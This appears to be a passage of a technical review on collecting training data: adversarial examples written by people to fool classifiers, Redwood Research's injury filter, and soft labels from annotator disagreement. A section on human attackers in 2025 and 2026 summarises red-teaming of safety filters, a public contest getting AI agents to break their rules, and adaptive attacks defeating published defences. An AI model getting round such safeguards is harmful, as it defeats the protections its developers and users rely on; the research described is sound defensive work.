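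Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. By the end, the dynamic condition was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary condition, which implies that ordinary data reached about 79%. It also beat the static condition by a smaller but statistically significant margin. The dynamic condition had fewer examples than the ordinary one, because 6,911 of its 11,000 statements passed the check, compared with 7,684 of the ordinary ones. An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged adversarial data the better value.

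Statements from the dynamic condition were longer and more varied, and their sentence structure grew more complex from round to round, while in the other two conditions it stayed about the same. The dynamic statements also contained fewer accidental clues to the label in their wording. A model that saw only the statement, without the passage, had to rely on such clues, and it could guess the label 75% of the time with ordinary data and 70% with dynamic data. A training set with fewer of these clues gives a network less opportunity to learn them instead of the task.

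The dynamic data also helped ALBERT, a newer model that the writers had never tried to fool. ALBERT scored 85.8% with the dynamic data and 83.1% with ordinary data, so it made about 16% fewer errors with the dynamic data.

### Why both results can hold

The results of the two experiments are more consistent than they first appear. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of adversarial data, and in the later experiment ordinary data also gave better results after one round. If the model never changes, writers can keep using whatever fools it, which narrows the training set. Retraining the model leads writers to look for other weaknesses, but it takes several rounds for their examples to cover a broad range.

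The two experiments also tested different things. Kaushik and colleagues tested robustness to a shift in the data, meaning how well a model handled new subjects and new styles of question. The 26% figure is for new statements about paragraphs that the model had trained on hundreds of times. When Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on two outside datasets, the models from all three conditions did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started with. In the two experiments, adversarial data helped with unfamiliar material mainly when the test was also collected adversarially, as DROP was.

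The main limit of a test bed with ten passages is that it covers each one far more densely than a real project could. The dynamic condition collected nearly 700 checked statements per passage, while Adversarial NLI, a large project for the field, averaged about 16. Collecting 700 for each of 10,000 passages would take seven million statements, or $7 million at a dollar each. Wallace and colleagues hope the benefits will extend to a wide range of passages as collection grows, but they didn't test this, and they studied only one task.

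If a developer can run only one round, mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones is safer than replacing the ordinary ones. Keeping the attempts that failed to fool the model also helps, as long as someone checks their labels.

### Help for writers

Writers get tired and repeat themselves, and giving them something to edit can help. In Dynabench's project on positive and negative texts, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited a real sentence from a review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences were more varied, and the workers generally changed a lot.

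A program can also suggest questions as people work. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues gave writers machine-generated suggestions that they could accept, change or reject. Writers worked over 30% faster, and the rate at which they fooled the model rose more than fivefold. In the 2021 paper *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, the same group trained a program on human-written adversarial questions to generate many more, which they filtered and used as training data. People fooled the resulting model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic questions. The new model also did better on nine of the 12 outside datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used. Generated questions can therefore greatly extend a small collection of human-written ones, though the program learned from attacks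 that people had already thought of.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) describes four rounds of data collection, each with a different way of helping the annotators. The resulting dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 German examples for training hate speech filters. Seven people with a university background each worked 30 hours, and two more joined for the last round. They were instructed to write examples that were clearly hate speech or clearly not, and to avoid exploiting grey areas in the definition.

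| Round | What people did | Examples | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote freely | 2,175 | 46.0% |
| 2 | Checked translations of English adversarial examples and wrote variations | 4,134 | 73.6% |
| 3 | Checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged | 3,227 | 1.5% |
| 4 | Edited difficult examples so that the label changed, and wrote some new ones | 1,460 | 39.4% |

The newspaper round is an efficient way to find confident mistakes. The team ran the model on a million newspaper sentences, and it flagged 8,056 as hate speech. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so nearly all of these had to be false alarms. People only needed to confirm that the sentences were not hate speech, starting with those the model was most confident about.

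Training on all four rounds raised the filter's score by 18 to 20 points, both on GAHD's test examples and on the German version of HateCheck. The score dropped slightly on the older datasets, which came from the web. In the last round, more than 30% of the writers' new entries still fooled the model.

To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from each to the original training data. The rounds in which people wrote or edited examples by hand were more effective, but a mixture gave the most consistent gains. Adding only newspaper sentences, nearly all of them harmless, made the filter less likely to flag anything, and its detection of direct threats on HateCheck fell by 27 percentage points. Detection fell by seven points with a mixture of 800 examples from all four rounds, and did not fall with the whole dataset. Dinan and colleagues' filter changed in the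 opposite direction, raising more false alarms after training on new data that contained only offensive attacks.

### The injury filter: aiming for no failures at all

Some systems must avoid even a single serious failure, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether they will. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied this problem with a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, and a second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a person or animal was newly injured. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

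The filter estimated the probability of an injury. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times. This cut-off was so strict that the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. But the system could replace those sentences, so readers who compared filtered and unfiltered text liked the two almost equally. Such a strict cut-off would be a much bigger problem in a comment filter, which can't replace a user's comment with another.

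The original filter trained on 166,210 labelled story snippets. The team then added adversarial examples from three sources, one after another:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, using a web page that displayed the filter's score.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that still got past the filter and had people label them.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904 examples.

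Each time, the team removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so any improvement could not come from having more data.

#### What adversarial training changed

Contractors then attacked the original and final filters, with and without the tool. The times are averages per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
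| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training therefore about doubled the effort needed to fool the filter, but an attacker with the tool could still succeed in under half an hour.

On ordinary stories there was no measurable change. The test set held 100,033 snippets, 2,447 of them with injuries, and both filters missed two. To estimate how often the complete system would let an injury through, the team also had to allow for repeated tries. If the filter accepts only one in ten continuations of some prompt, that prompt will be underrepresented among accepted snippets, although the system still has to produce something for it. The team therefore gave each prompt the weight

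$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{\text{accept}}(x)}$$

where $\hat{p}_{\text{accept}}(x)$ is the share of 100 sample continuations that the filter accepted. A prompt with one acceptance in ten gets a weight of 10.

The estimated failure rate was 0.003%, or about one in 33,000, before any adversarial training and 0.0022% afterwards. The confidence intervals, 0 to 0.007% and 0 to 0.0056%, overlap almost completely. The original filter was already so reliable on ordinary stories that 100,000 labelled snippets were too few to detect an improvement or a moderate decline. Most of its reliability came from ordinary training and the strict cut-off.

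#### Writers drifted towards borderline cases

As the filters improved, contractors' examples became less blatant. A typical one implied that someone had cut a person's throat the day before. Two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary test snippets, but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones.

The instructions encouraged this, because contractors had to push the filter's score as low as they could while keeping the injury, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury hard to notice. Training on such examples usefully teaches the filter where labellers draw the line between injury and no injury, but it may do little to prevent the blatant failures that the project cared about most. The attack times are also weaker evidence if more of the successes against the final filter are borderline, because "26 minutes" is then the time to find a milder kind of failure.

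#### A more modest reading

Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of the study, calling the announcement's tone "overly positive". Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* explains why. After publication, a team member used the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. The example took about 40 minutes to find.

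The follow-up suggests that the filter had not learned to handle even familiar attacks well. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified over 99% of the rewritten validation examples as harmless. The model may have been too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team also suspects that part of the measured gain came from the filter detecting signs that a snippet had been rewritten and rating those snippets as riskier, without getting better at recognising injuries in other snippets.

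Redwood Research suggests three changes: rewarding contractors for blatant injuries instead of low scores, retraining far more often, and choosing a task in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. The team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. The static condition of Wallace and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness. Frequent retraining helped there, but it is unclear whether it would have made this project succeed. The task was also a poor fit for the team's aims, because the filter could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. A larger model might have fixed that without teaching the team much about keeping capable systems safe. Redwood Research regards the result as weak evidence about what better execution might achieve.

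### Human attackers in 2025 and 2026

Automated attacks are now common, but developers such as Anthropic still pay people to attack their models. Much of this work tests finished systems, whereas the projects above used human attacks mainly as training data.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters for dangerous requests on examples generated by language models. People then spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None of them found a method that, by itself, made the protected model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected one. This result does not rule out smaller failures, or methods that other people or more hours of testing might have found.

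Large public contests can find more attacks. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues invited the public to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants submitted 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Even this low rate matters because an attacker can try many times and needs only one success.

People can also find successful attacks when a developer's own automated tests find none. In their 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had let almost no attacks succeed in their original evaluations. Stronger automated attacks, adapted to each defence, got past most of the defences over 90% of the time, and the more than 500 participants in a contest found a way past every defence they faced.

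## Collecting people's uncertainty and training on it

Teams that collect adversarial examples, such as Wallace and colleagues, usually discard the examples that people can't agree on. This makes sense when the aim is to show that a model is wrong, but a model in use will also be given examples that have no clear answer. Developers who want the model to be uncertain about those examples can record the share of people who chose each answer and train on those shares as a soft label.

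### What a soft label changes

Suppose ten people label a comment as hate, harassment or harmless. Six choose hate, three harassment and one harmless. A majority vote gives the hard label "hate", while the soft label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table gives the cross-entropy loss of two predictions against each label.

| Prediction | Loss against the hard label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
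| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.51 | 0.90 |

With the hard label, training favours the confident prediction and keeps pushing the probability of hate towards 1. With the soft label, the confident prediction has about twice the loss of the other prediction. Most of that loss comes from harassment, which three people chose but which the confident prediction gives a probability of only 0.01. This class adds 0.3 × 4.61 = 1.38 to the loss.

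No prediction can bring the loss against this soft label below 0.90, because cross-entropy has two parts:

$$L = H(y) + \sum_k y_k \ln \frac{y_k}{p_k}$$

As before, $y_k$ is the label's probability for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the network's. $H(y)$ is the entropy of the votes, which training can't change. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the prediction matches the votes and about 0.96 for the confident prediction. Researchers often use it to measure how far a model's probabilities are from people's votes.

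In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) point out that the majority label is the best training target only if every other class has a probability of zero. A photograph that one person in five takes for a different animal doesn't meet this condition.

### Three ways of asking

Peterson and colleagues collected one vote from each of many people. They showed the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 to 2,571 crowd workers, who picked one of ten classes as quickly and accurately as they could. Each worker labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes for $1.50. The result is CIFAR-10H, the dataset that Zhang and Evans later used. It holds 511,400 votes, about 51 per image. The soft label is the share of votes for each class:

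$$y_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_m = k]$$

where $M$ is the number of people and $c_m$ is the class that person $m$ chose. Nobody has to put a number on their own confidence, so the method works even if people are badly calibrated. But it captures doubt only when doubt leads people to different answers. Suppose everyone thinks an image is 51% likely to be a truck and 49% likely to be a car. Every vote goes to "truck", and the soft label is the same as for an image that nobody doubts. A vote share also counts a careless click as if it were real doubt.

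Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, used this example to argue for asking people directly. In their dataset, CIFAR-10S, 248 people labelled 1,000 of the same images, mostly ones that had divided the CIFAR-10H voters. For each image, they named the most likely class and gave it a probability, named a second class if they wished, and ticked every class that the image definitely did not show. The instructions also asked them to consider how 100 other crowd workers might answer. About six people judged each image, and the soft label is the average of their probabilities:

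$$y_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_{mk}$$

where $r_{mk}$ is the probability that person $m$ gives class $k$. Most people leave some probability unassigned, so a rule has to distribute it. If someone gives "truck" 70% and "car" 20%, and rules out six of the other eight classes, the last two get 5% each.

This method assumes that people's stated probabilities are roughly right, which critics doubt. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) notes that accurate probabilities are often hard to give, so a project may still need several labellers. Collins and colleagues reply that careful questioning can produce reliable probabilities, and that forcing people to name one class discards all their uncertainty. They concede that "50%" may mean different things to different people.

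Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, avoided numbers because psychologists have found people markedly overconfident when they give numerical estimates. They showed images of digits to 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The team required an answer for every digit because people who see a list of options tend to tick the first plausible one and neglect the rest. If $a_{mk}$ is 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and $w$ for "unsure", the soft label is

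$$y_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{a_{mk}}{\sum_j a_{mj}}$$

If "unsure" has a weight $w$ of 0.5, someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes two thirds to 4 and one third to 9. If $w$ is 1, the split is even. A person who answers "no" to all ten digits contributes to an extra class for images that show no digit. The method doesn't need calibrated numbers, but it assumes that "unsure" means about the same to everyone, and the researchers have to decide how much weight it gets. The models they trained with the two values of $w$ were almost equally good.

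The table compares the time that each method takes.

| | People per image | Time per person | Total time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 1.8 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Stated probabilities (CIFAR-10S) | 6 | 32 seconds | 192 seconds |
| Yes, no or unsure (digits) | 6 | 12.5 seconds | 75 seconds |

CIFAR-10S needs far fewer people than CIFAR-10H but about twice as much labelling time. Pay per image was similar, at about 43 cents and 38 cents. The last row may make its method look too fast, because digits are easier to judge than small blurry photographs. But its time includes instructions, while the 1.8 seconds does not.

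### Accuracy and confidence with CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image network with the official hard labels and again with the soft labels. Because the votes covered CIFAR-10's test images, the team trained each network on 9,000 of those images and tested it on the 50,000 official training images.

They also tested robustness to a shift in the data, using sets of images that were increasingly different from CIFAR-10. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, included animals that only loosely fit their class, such as zebras labelled as horses and gazelles labelled as deer.

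| | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy loss on ImageNet-Far | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels gave better results for every network on every test set. The paper stresses that the gain in accuracy grew as the test images became less familiar. The share of errors removed did not grow, however. It was about 6% on CIFAR-10 and about 4% on ImageNet-Far.

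The improvement in loss was much larger, and it is convincing because the team computed the losses against the official hard labels, so reproducing the votes did not in itself lower a network's loss. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

### Soft labels under computed attacks

Zhang and Evans found that robust models tend to fail on images that people are unsure about, which raises the question of whether training on that uncertainty makes a model harder to attack. Peterson and colleagues tested this by taking networks already trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set and training them further on either hard or soft labels. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 4.

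Under a single-step attack, soft labels raised accuracy for five of the eight networks, made no difference for one and lowered it slightly for two. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%, and average accuracy rose from about 21% to 24.5%. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy fell to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft labels.

The paper concludes that human soft labels make networks more robust, based mainly on the loss rising more slowly under attack. But a lower loss can mean only that the network is less confident in its wrong answers. For the Shake-Shake network, accuracy under the single-step attack was 39% with both kinds of label, while the loss was 4.0 with hard labels and 2.1 with soft ones. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under an attack with twice the limit on changes to the image, so soft labels are no substitute for adversarial training.

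### Similar results from six people per image

Collins and colleagues tested whether probabilities from about six people could replace votes from 51. They trained three types of network on 7,000 images, changing the labels of 900 and keeping the official hard labels for the rest. The table shows results on 3,000 other images, using CIFAR-10H votes as the reference. Lower is better in both columns.

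| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Uniform (10% for every class) | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| Votes from about 51 people | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Probabilities from about six people | 1.37 | 0.203 |

The two kinds of human soft label performed about equally well, so asking people for probabilities gave comparable results with about 8.5 times fewer labellers. The uniform labels, used as a control, contain no information about what an image shows, but they improved calibration as much as the human labels did. The team had chosen most of the 900 images because people disagreed about them, so even a uniform label marked them as difficult. The calibration gain in this experiment therefore seems to have come from identifying the ambiguous images. How people's answers divided among the classes mattered for the loss, which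 depends on the probability of every class.

Stated probabilities were most useful when very few people labelled each image. With one person per image, a vote is a hard label, and the loss under a single-step attack was 19.2 with votes, compared with 12.6 with stated probabilities. When the team compared the methods by total labelling time instead of the number of people, neither had a clear advantage. Asking for probabilities therefore makes most sense where qualified labellers are scarce, as in medicine.

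A shorter question might work nearly as well. Collins and colleagues simulated asking people only for the two most likely classes, with no probabilities. When training used one person's answer at a time, the loss was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full set of questions, a difference well within the margin of error. They estimate that six people would need a total of 77 seconds per image for the short version, instead of 192.

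### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

Collecting new votes can also correct a wrong label. If the official label of an image is "cat" and most of 51 people choose "dog", training on the votes will help even if the spread of the votes is useless. Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels with the official hard labels, so some of their gains could come from corrected labels.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained each network on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. This let them measure the gain from correcting labels (original versus majority) separately from the gain from keeping people's disagreement (majority versus soft). They used about 3,000 digits from MNIST and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST, a collection in which a program blends two digits into one image and a trained model labels it. People's most frequent answer differed from the original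 label for about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the generated ones.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for LeNet, the strongest of three small networks. The new majority labels serve as the correct answers. "Unanimous" means everyone who saw the image gave it the same label.

| Test images | Gain from corrected labels | Gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
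| MNIST, disputed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Generated digits, unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Generated digits, disputed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

On MNIST, where the original labels were mostly right, correction added nothing and soft labels produced a small gain. On the generated digits, correction accounted for most of the improvement on unanimous images. An experimenter who left out the majority labels would have attributed all 18.8 points to the soft labels. CIFAR-10's official labels are probably much closer in quality to MNIST's than to those of the generated digits, so correction is unlikely to explain everything that Peterson and colleagues found.

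Soft labels had a larger effect on how closely the network's probabilities matched people's. For disputed MNIST digits, the divergence was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. For unanimous digits, it was about 0.18 with all three. An average over the whole test set would hide this difference, and a developer whose examples are nearly all clear would gain very little from soft labels.

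The networks were small and trained on only about 2,000 images at a time. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same results for medical images or language.

### Three datasets, one gain in accuracy

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested both text and photographs in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They used large pretrained models to turn each example into a list of numbers, then trained only a small classifier on those numbers, ten times for each type of label. Their hard labels were majority votes from the same people, so label correction can't explain the results.

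| Dataset | Votes per example | Accuracy, hard to soft | Divergence, hard to soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does a statement follow from a text?) | 100 | 51.8% to 55.3% | 0.367 to 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (how polite is a text?) | 6.7 | 52.0% to 52.0% | 0.430 to 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, a sample with many ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% to 78.1% | 0.596 to 0.406 |

The paper's figures work out to reductions in divergence of 32% on the photographs and 13% and 16% on the two text datasets. The average is therefore about 20%, not the 32% the paper reports. All three reductions were statistically significant, but accuracy rose significantly only on ChaosNLI.

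Even that gain may depend on the model. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used the same ChaosNLI examples but retrained a whole language model that had already learned the task. Accuracy was 76.9% with hard labels and 77.8% with soft ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the split in their votes is the correct answer, not a noisy estimate of one. Their results fit this view but don't prove it, because they used the same kind of votes to judge the models. Kohli tested part of this problem by training on the votes of 80 of the 100 people and testing against those of the other 20, and soft labels still did clearly better. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from fitting the quirks of particular voters, but it could still reflect a bias that all the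 voters share. On questions such as politeness, the split can also depend on who the voters are.

### Calibrated against whom?

In Kohli's experiment, soft labels made calibration worse by the usual measure, with a calibration error of 0.098 compared with 0.036 for hard labels. This is because a prediction counts as right under that measure if it matches the majority vote.

Suppose people split 62%, 25% and 13% between three classes on each of a large group of examples, and a model gives those same probabilities. The usual measure of calibration counts the majority's choice as right, so the model is badly underconfident by that measure, because it is right every time but its confidence is only 62%. The model is perfectly calibrated if "right" means agreeing with a person chosen at random.

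The definition a developer needs depends on the use. A filter that must predict a review panel's decision should be calibrated to the panel's majority. If the aim is to estimate how many readers would find a comment insulting, the vote shares are the better reference.

### Label smoothing

Votes cost money, so researchers have looked for ways to make soft labels without them. The simplest is label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all the classes:

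$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y$ is the hard label, $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets how much probability to spread across them. With three classes and $\alpha$ at 0.3, every comment labelled "hate" gets (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A comment that split voters six to three to one, with most choosing "hate", gets the same probabilities as one that everybody called hateful.

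Kohli tried five values of $\alpha$ on ChaosNLI. For two of these values, the table shows the divergence from people's votes, with the test examples split into three groups by how much people disagreed.

| Training labels | Little disagreement | Some | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
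| Votes from 100 people | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Moderate smoothing improved the match on disputed examples and slightly worsened it on clear ones. Heavy smoothing did better than human votes on the most disputed examples but more than doubled the divergence on clear ones. Averaged over all examples, the best smoothing gave a divergence of 0.175, about halfway between hard labels (0.226) and human soft labels (0.136).

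Smoothing did not help the model recognise which examples were ambiguous. Kohli measured this by correlating the entropy of the model's predictions with the entropy of the votes. The correlation was 0.49 with hard labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with human soft labels. This correlation is the figure that matters if a developer wants to send the most doubtful comments to a moderator.

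### Mixup and distillation

Mixup also creates soft labels without asking anyone. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.7, a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog become one overlaid image with the label 70% cat and 30% dog. The network trains on many artificial examples between classes, but gets no information about which real photographs are ambiguous.

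*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared these methods on CIFAR-10H by training one type of network from scratch on 8,000 images, and repeated the comparison ten times.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss against votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.553 |
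| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.510 |

Mixup gave the highest accuracy, so a developer who cares only about picking the right class could skip collecting the extra votes. But mixup's calibration error was about five times that of human soft labels, and higher than that of majority labels.

Peterson and colleagues also tested how much it helps to judge each image separately. They averaged the votes within each class, which gave one soft label for all cats, another for all dogs, and so on. For the VGG network, the loss against people's votes was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.47 with mixup, 0.42 with these class averages and 0.34 with a separate soft label for each image. More than half of the improvement over hard labels therefore came from knowing which classes people tend to confuse. A project could learn which classes these are from votes on a modest sample of images.

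In distillation, the soft labels are the output probabilities of another trained model. Peterson and colleagues pooled the predictions of eight networks trained on hard labels to test whether they could replace labels from people. The pooled predictions had a loss of 0.41 against people's votes, which was better than any of the eight networks alone but worse than VGG trained on human soft labels.

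The generated digits' original labels were a model's output probabilities, and training on them worked badly. LeNet matched these labels on 88% of disputed images but matched people's majority answer on only 56%. When trained on human soft labels instead, it matched the majority answer on 65%. The images were unusual and the model that labelled them was fairly simple, so a better model might come closer to people's answers.

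### Adjusting confidence after training

Developers can also train on hard labels and use votes afterwards to correct the model's confidence. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The scaling leaves the most probable class unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

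*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) applied several such corrections to networks for CIFAR-10, fitting them on 5,000 images and testing them on another 5,000. It counted a prediction as right when it matched a label drawn at random from the votes for that image. A version that needed only each image's majority label cut calibration error from 4.29% to 1.57% for one network and from 4.48% to 2.37% for another.

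This is far cheaper than collecting votes for a whole training set, but a model can't learn from a single number which examples are ambiguous. When Kohli applied temperature scaling to the models trained with label smoothing, the best correlation with people's disagreement was still only 0.49.

### When a handful of votes is too noisy

Few projects can afford 50 or 100 votes per example. Some of Perspective's labels came from only three people, so a class could only have a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For the comment on which people split 60%, 30% and 10%, three random voters would all agree about 24% of the time, which would make the comment look perfectly clear. About 73% of the time, none of them would choose the rarest answer. Ten voters would all agree only about 0.6% of the time, but they would still miss the rarest answer about 35% of the time.

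Kohli drew smaller samples from the 100 votes for each ChaosNLI example and retrained the model on them. The table shows how much of the improvement from replacing hard labels with 100-vote soft labels remained at each sample size.

| Votes per example | Match with people's votes (divergence) | Knowing which examples are ambiguous (entropy correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
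| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three votes are usually enough to estimate roughly how popular the leading answer is, which largely determines the divergence. Entropy also depends on the less common answers, which take more votes to estimate. The pattern was similar for a dataset of conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe, where three votes achieved 90% of the improvement for divergence and 62% for entropy.

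A handful of votes is therefore too noisy to identify ambiguous examples. Identifying them took about 20 votes or more in Kohli's main experiment, though the number will vary with the task. A few votes can still be a better training target than a hard label. Soft labels from three votes gave a lower divergence (0.154) than hard labels from the majority of all 100 votes (0.232). However, Kohli used all 100 votes on a separate set of examples to decide when to stop training, so a real project with three votes would probably do a little worse.

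One remedy is to add a small amount $a$ to the count of every class before computing the shares:

$$y_k = \frac{n_k + a}{M + Ka}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of votes for class $k$. With three classes and $a$ at 1/3, three votes for "hate" become (0.83, 0.08, 0.08) instead of (1, 0, 0). With ten votes per example, this achieved 99% of the improvement in divergence but only 87% of the improvement in knowing which examples were ambiguous. The formula works like label smoothing that fades as votes accumulate, so it has some of the same weakness.

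Another remedy is to train on individual votes instead of their average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave the network one person's vote as a hard label on each pass through the data and a different person's on the next. The average loss over the votes equals the loss against the soft label, so both methods aim for the same probabilities. With ten votes per image, however, single votes gave a loss of 0.537 against the full set of votes, compared with 0.579 for the soft label. Single votes also did better with 5, 25 and 50 votes per image, but the two methods performed about equally well with the full set.

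A likely reason is that a network can memorise a fixed soft label, including its sampling errors, more easily than a label that keeps changing. The evidence is modest, since the team ran each comparison only five times and no single difference stays significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But in *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) similarly concluded from theory and experiments that keeping labels separate is better when labellers make many errors or each example has few labels. Collins and colleagues also got better results by using one person's answer at a time. The method costs nothing extra if the project has stored the individual votes.

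The size of the dataset matters too. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) used information theory and more than a million human judgements of images to compare types of label. It found that hard labels make sense when there are plenty of training examples, and soft labels are worth their higher price when examples are few or the model will face unfamiliar data. None of the experiments in the tables above used human soft labels for more than 9,000 training examples, though some models had first learned from many more hard labels. How much soft labels would add to a large dataset is therefore less clear.

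## Who the labellers are and what their disagreement means

Suppose six of ten labellers call a comment acceptable and four object, so the soft label gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.4. If the four objectors are the only labellers who belong to the group the comment targets, 0.4 describes neither group, because everyone in the targeted group objects and nobody outside it does. The soft label would be the same if the four objectors had nothing in common.

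The average also depends on who happens to be labelling. If a share $s$ of the labellers belongs to the targeted group, and the two groups object at rates $a$ and $b$, the expected soft label is

$$y = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the label is the targeted group's share of the labellers. If that share is 10% and a project picks three labellers at random, it will pick nobody from the group about 73% of the time, and a majority of the three will object less than 3% of the time.

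People who disagree about a label are often confident, so a soft label of 0.4 from ten people does not necessarily mean that each was unsure. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people whether a statement followed from a caption and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two.

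### Beliefs predict ratings better than race or gender

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The table shows how strongly each belief correlated with a person's average rating of those five posts.

| | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
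|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Squaring the first figure shows that scores for racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. Race and gender mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 and white participants at 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap between women and men was about the same size.

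The pattern changed with the type of post. People with traditional values rated swearing as more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), while Black and white participants' ratings of posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

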